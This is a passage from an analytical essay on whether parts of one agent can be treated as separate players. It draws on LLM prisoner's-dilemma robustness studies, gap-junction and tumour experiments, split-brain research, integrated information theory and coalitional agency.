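The main objection to such experiments is that language models can change their behaviour when researchers change details that shouldn't matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They described every agent as strategic and keen to maximize its payoff, but wrote this description as prose, a list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Changing from prose to a list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the format changed cooperation by only about 1 point.

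A follow-up by the same group, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), gives somewhat different figures. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions of each detail. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
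| Format of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game's rules | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the record of past moves | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

The format of the record mattered much less than that of the agent's description. This comparison doesn't test limited memory, because agents received the same history whether it was a table or a story, with or without summary statistics. The prompt's language can matter too. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) finds that models often reverse their behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma when the prompt changes from English to Vietnamese.

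Repeated play can magnify a small difference. Changing from prose to a list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, and by 75 points when two copies played each other. Each copy presumably responded to the other's defections with more of its own, much as the modules in the running game would under a strict rule. With DeepSeek, the change had a smaller effect when the model played against a copy of itself.

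The percentages in the donation game therefore don't measure how cooperative a model is in general. A different description of the agents might have changed them as much as gossip did. We can be more confident that gossip raises cooperation, because Zhu and colleagues gave the agents in both conditions the same instructions for choosing actions, and cooperation rose in eight models from several developers. Gossip also raised payoffs in a simulated investment game and a simulated market. The comparison is still worth repeating with the agents described in several formats, because gossip can't raise cooperation if a description makes agents defect whatever they learn.

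Two other findings hardly depend on how models respond to prompts. In the stag hunt, four reversed choices will defeat a unanimous group of five whichever model makes them. In the marketplace, an honest merchant loses sales only through mistaken complaints, so tolerating more complaints than mistakes usually produce protects it. The drop in lying is less secure because, although it appeared in all four models, it depended on the content of one note, which is the kind of sensitivity that Ye and colleagues warn about.

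### What can separate players tell us about parts of one agent?

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the players' goals, or at least their payoffs. Fudenberg and colleagues paid people for their points, and Zhu and colleagues wrote self-interest into the prompt. Such games can't show whether a brain system or a layer of a neural network has an aim of its own. The persona results leave this uncertain even for language-model agents. If rewriting an agent's description as a list changes its behavior as much as a new payoff would, an engineer can't safely infer its aims from its instructions.

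The people in the laboratory also had advantages that an agent's parts may lack. They knew the error rate and the payoffs, and they saw each player's move separately. The student's drives to read and to go out, for example, couldn't tell from missed deadlines how often the other had defected. But the people were strangers who met for about eight rounds. Two modules that share a processor for years have more at stake, so they might be more willing to cooperate.

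To cooperate despite frequent accidents, many people in the experiments used simple rules that only required counting to two. They didn't need the finely tuned randomizing of belief-free strategies, which theorists developed for private signals. A module could follow such a rule if it stored the last two signals, but one that stored only the latest signal couldn't tell a first defection from a second.

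A part should be more lenient the more often its evidence is wrong. A dieter who judges portions by eye will sometimes overeat by accident, so her later selves should wait for a second bad day before they give up on the diet. A smoker rarely lights a cigarette by accident, so her later selves have much less reason to overlook the first one. This is another reason why a bright line works better for the smoker than for the dieter.

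## Does sharing information turn a set of parts into one agent?

In the laboratory games, clearer evidence would help players cooperate, but each would still have a separate payoff. Some biologists and neuroscientists believe that a direct enough exchange of information makes the parts into a single agent. If so, an agent whose parts share everything has no monitoring problem, because it has no separate parts left to monitor one another. Game theory suggests, however, that parts can share all their information and still have different payoffs.

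### Cells that cannot tell whose signal it is

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin defines a self by the largest goals, in space and time, that a system can pursue. A single cell mostly regulates its own chemistry and immediate surroundings. Together, the cells of an axolotl can regrow a lost leg and stop when it is complete, even though leg length is not a property of any single cell.

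In Levin's account, cells come to pursue such goals by exchanging signals, particularly through *gap junctions*, channels that directly connect the insides of neighbouring cells. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) explains why this differs from ordinary communication. Suppose an injury causes a surge of calcium in one cell, and the calcium spreads to its neighbours. Nothing about the calcium shows which cell was injured, so a neighbour can't tell this trace from one of its own. *Bioelectric networks* describes the result as partly erasing each cell's individual identity.

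Levin concludes that cells in a body are just as selfish as single-celled organisms, but that the self they work for is larger. He explains cancer as the result of a cell losing its connections to other cells. The self it works for then shrinks to the cell alone, and the cell multiplies and spreads at the body's expense.

Doctor and colleagues claim that coupled cells can't hide information from each other, and also that a cell can't injure its neighbour without suffering the same effects within seconds. The second claim is about payoffs rather than information, and it could secure cooperation without any monitoring. Suppose each module's payoff in the running game became a mixture, with weight w on the other module's original payoff and 1 − w on its own. Hoarding raises the hoarder's original payoff by 1 and lowers the other module's by 3, so it would change the hoarder's mixed payoff by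 (1 − w) − 3w, or 1 − 4w. Once w reaches 1/4, hoarding no longer raises the hoarder's mixed payoff, even if the modules meet only once and never learn what the other did.

Signals that don't show which part they came from would, by contrast, make it harder to punish the right part, just as you can't tell from a late run which module hoarded. If gap junctions do keep cells cooperating, they probably do so more by spreading the consequences of each cell's behaviour than by improving monitoring.

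### What the experiments found

Levin describes embryos in which experimenters disturbed the signals that distinguish left from right. Each side then took on a left or right identity at random, but all the cells on that side took on the same identity. This coordination doesn't show that the cells have become one self, because separate players in a coordination game would also try to match.

Experiments on flatworms suggest that connected cells also store information together. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes worms that regrew with two heads after researchers briefly blocked their gap junctions with a drug. These worms grew two heads again when researchers cut them in plain water, long after the drug had left their tissues. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, a similar treatment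 made another species regrow heads shaped like those of other flatworms, although the drug does not alter the worms' genetic sequences.

The evidence on cancer is more mixed. Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, used cancer-causing genes to start tumour-like growths in frog embryos. They also gave cells far from the growths an extra ion channel, which made the inside of those cells more electrically negative. This reduced the share of embryos with growths by 29 per cent for one gene and by 35 or 39 per cent for another (the paper gives both figures). The cancer-causing protein was still present, so signals from distant cells must have affected whether growths formed.

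A later experiment tested gap junctions directly, and its results are awkward for the simple version of Levin's account. In Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, about 35 per cent of embryos with a cancer-causing gene developed tumours. If isolation makes cells defect, blocking gap junctions should have raised this figure, but it fell:

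| Where the researchers blocked gap junctions | Change in embryos with tumours |
|---|---|
| On the tumour's side of the embryo | −6.6 points |
| On the opposite side | −15.8 points |
| Throughout the embryo | −5.8 points |

Adding gap junctions that stayed open raised the figure by 6 to 11 points, except when the researchers added them only on the tumour's side. The tumour cells also weren't isolated, since a dye passed from the tumour into the surrounding tissue in all five embryos the researchers checked.

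Other evidence points the opposite way. Chernet and colleagues cite a finding that mice lacking a gap-junction protein developed liver tumours 25 times as often, and they note that most clinically relevant tumour cells make less of these proteins. To explain their own results, they propose that the two sides of an embryo send each other a signal that limits cell division. In their model, cells with blocked junctions can't detect this signal, so they send a stronger one, which suppresses tumours on the other side. They built the model to fit the results, so its close fit is weak support. But it also predicted that the effect would be stronger between left and right than between back and belly, and a further experiment confirmed this.

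Communication between distant cells clearly affects tumours, but more communication sometimes helps tumours grow. The idea that cells merge into a larger self when they connect is an interpretation, which *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* presents as a hypothesis.

### When surgeons cut the channel

If sharing information turns parts into one agent, cutting the main channel between two parts should leave two agents. Surgeons did something close to this in split-brain patients when they cut the corpus callosum, the main link between the hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives visual input mainly from the opposite side of the visual field, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech.

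*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers on both sides of the debate, describes the classic findings. When experimenters flashed the word "Texas" on the left side, a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but couldn't explain why. In another test, they flashed a digit on the left, and Joe guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he guessed correctly. This looks like two agents cooperating through a very narrow channel, although Joe may have known the digit and found it hard to say.

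Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic view in *Split brain* (2017). The two patients they tested couldn't compare objects across the two halves of the visual field, as expected, but they knew when an object was present anywhere in view. They also recognized its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious perceiver.

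Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that the hemispheres may have learned to inform each other through *cross-cueing*, for example by tiny movements of the eyes or face. In an earlier study, a patient could name digits from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but took longer to name larger ones. He explained that he counted silently until one number stood out. Another patient saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, and drew a fire and a dog but never a hot dog. Volz and colleagues add that information may also pass through deeper connections that surgery left intact, and that either hemisphere can control simple pointing with either hand.

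Pinto's team objected that cross-cueing should take time, yet patients located objects about as fast when one hemisphere saw the object and the other controlled the hand as when the same hemisphere did both. Volz and colleagues replied that the patients had had years to practise. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, again concluded that conscious processes remain unified while automatic ones are split.

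De Haan and colleagues consider the question open and suggest a test. A patient would silently choose one of four options by imagining a particular activity, and a scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently and favoured no option, their choices would match only about one time in four.

This debate is about how many conscious perceivers there are, not whether the hemispheres have different aims. These experiments don't show that one hemisphere gains at the other's expense. Soon after surgery, some patients have a hand that moves outside their control, but most seem to behave normally in daily life and report feeling unchanged. Nobody has observed their daily behaviour very systematically. Still, losing a great deal of shared information does not seem to have made the hemispheres work against each other, perhaps because whatever happens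 to their shared body affects them both.

### Putting a number on integration

*Integrated information theory* links consciousness to a quantity called *phi*, which measures how far a system's parts depend on one another. According to *An information integration theory of consciousness*, cutting the corpus callosum replaces one conscious system with two. One version of phi is

**what the whole system's past reveals about its present − the sum of what each part's own past reveals about that part's present,**

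with the system divided into the two parts that depend least on each other. A camera with a million independent light sensors registers a lot of information, but its phi is 0 because no sensor affects another.

The running game shows why we can't use phi to judge whether parts share an aim. Suppose each module copies what the other did in the previous period, and all four combinations of moves are equally common. The pair's past moves completely determine its present ones, which is 2 bits of information, and a module's own past move gives no information about its present one, so phi is 2 bits. Each module gets an average payoff of 1. Two modules that cooperate in every period get 2 each, but their phi is 0 because their behaviour never varies.

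Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, calculated phi for 68 groups of four people, using only the record of who communicated when. Groups with higher phi tended to do better on a range of tasks, such as brainstorming and solving puzzles. The correlation was 0.40 for face-to-face groups and 0.35 for groups using text chat. Across both conditions, phi accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in performance.

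Groups of Wikipedia editors with a higher phi also tended to produce better articles, but the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.13. Once Engel and Malone accounted for the numbers of editors and edits, phi was no longer significantly higher for the best class of articles than for the worst. They acknowledge that other measures, such as how evenly members take part, might predict performance equally well. The four-person groups had a common task from the start, so the study can't show whether integration creates common aims. Phi might also be high in a family quarrel, where everyone reacts to everyone else but they don't share an aim.

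### Seeing everything and still disagreeing

If the two modules can read each other's complete logs, they can sustain cooperation when δ is at least 1/3, as the first section showed. But permanent hoarding remains an equilibrium, because each module's payoff still depends on getting processor time for itself. More information can also make cooperation harder, as it did for cartel members who could use sales data to choose the best moment to cheat.

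If the modules do cooperate, an observer who sees only their behaviour can't tell them from a single agent that maximizes their total payoff. Both release spare time in every period. They differ in what they would do if circumstances changed:

| Change | Modules with separate aims | Modules that both maximize the total |
|---|---|---|
| Both learn which run will be the last | Both hoard from the start | Both keep cooperating |
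| δ falls from 0.9 to 0.2 | Both hoard | Both keep cooperating |
| One module can no longer respond to hoarding | The other hoards | Both keep cooperating |

A group whose members see everything and cooperate in equilibrium therefore differs from a single agent, because its cooperation depends on members expecting a response if they defect. By this standard, many people are not single agents either. A smoker who resists today only because a lapse would affect tomorrow's choice would give in if tomorrow's self could never find out.

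Levin could accept much of this. He describes a body as many nested selves, whose parts can have different goals and work against each other. But he argues that a part remains a separate self only to the extent that it restricts information from its neighbours. The modules are a counterexample, because they restrict no information and still have separate goals.

### Coalitions that keep their members' aims

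A recent proposal called *coalitional agency* treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that keep their own goals. The usual alternative is to give the group one utility function. A theorem by John Harsanyi shows that, under assumptions many economists find reasonable, this function must be a weighted average of the members' utility functions.

Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and every slice is worth the same to them. If the group maximizes a weighted average of their utilities, whoever has more weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the group doesn't care who gets the cake, so a slight extra consideration could lead it to give one of them everything. They could toss a coin, but an agent with a single utility function never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes. The loser would also have a reason to back out.

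A coalition would instead agree on a way of making decisions that is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. For example, if Bob cuts a cake and Alice chooses a piece, Bob does best to cut two pieces that he values equally. For more complicated agents, the proposal includes markets in which members bet on what will happen, auctions for the right to carry out a plan, and votes on what to aim for. The proposal is still a rough sketch, and nobody has proved that these procedures would work together.

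Bob can cut the cake safely without knowing Alice's tastes, so a good procedure can reduce how much the parts need to know about one another's wishes. But the parts still need to observe one another's actions. If Bob can secretly eat some of Alice's piece overnight, they have a monitoring problem.

Critics of the proposal defend the single utility function. Suppose two parties share a budget that buys 12 slices for whichever is cheaper to supply or 6 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. If they split the budget, each expects 4.5 slices. If they spend it all on the cheaper one, each expects 6, so both should agree in advance to do that. More generally, the critics argue, bargainers who take every available joint gain will maximize some weighted average of their utilities, perhaps after a coin toss to settle the weights.

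Defenders of splitting the budget reply that such a deal rewards both Alice and Bob for overstating the cost of supplying the other or understating their own, and that whoever turns out to be more expensive will want to leave. This disagreement depends largely on monitoring. The critics are right that Alice and Bob can do better than by splitting the budget if they can verify the costs and hold each other to the deal. Otherwise, a procedure that gives each less on average may be the best they can rely on.

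Another objection is that a theory of agency needn't include parts, because a single agent could consult other agents and do what their coalition would want. We could similarly describe a company entirely through contracts between individuals, but that would make a dispute between two departments harder to explain. Leaving parts out of a theory of agency likewise makes conflicts inside an agent harder to explain.

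### Evidence, memory and objectives

"Sharing information" can mean that parts share evidence or that they share a memory, and neither is the same as sharing an objective.

- **Shared evidence** means that the parts receive the same signals about what is happening.
- **Shared memory** means that each part's later behaviour can depend on what any of them went through. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, no single cell both touches the lever and receives the food. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* concludes that the memory belongs to the cells as a collective.
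- **A shared objective** means that the parts rank outcomes in the same way.

| Case | Evidence | Memory | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells joined by gap junctions | Shared, but not labelled by cell | Apparently shared, as in two-headed worms | Uncertain, though they share many consequences |
| Hemispheres after surgery | Partly shared | Presumably shared for events before surgery | Probably shared |
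| Engel and Malone's four-person groups | Mostly shared | Partly shared | Shared for the task |
| Modules with open logs | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| The absent-minded driver's selves | Not shared | Not shared | Shared |

The driver's selves need only better information, but the modules need threats even though they already know everything. Parts can share all their evidence and memory and still have different objectives, so we need to know those objectives to predict whether the parts will have to deter one another.

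Sharing information could still gradually make the parts' objectives converge if the parts learn what to pursue from the signals they share. An engineer could test this by giving two learning modules a common memory but separate rewards. If, after training, either module still hoarded when the other could no longer respond, the common memory would not have given them a common objective.
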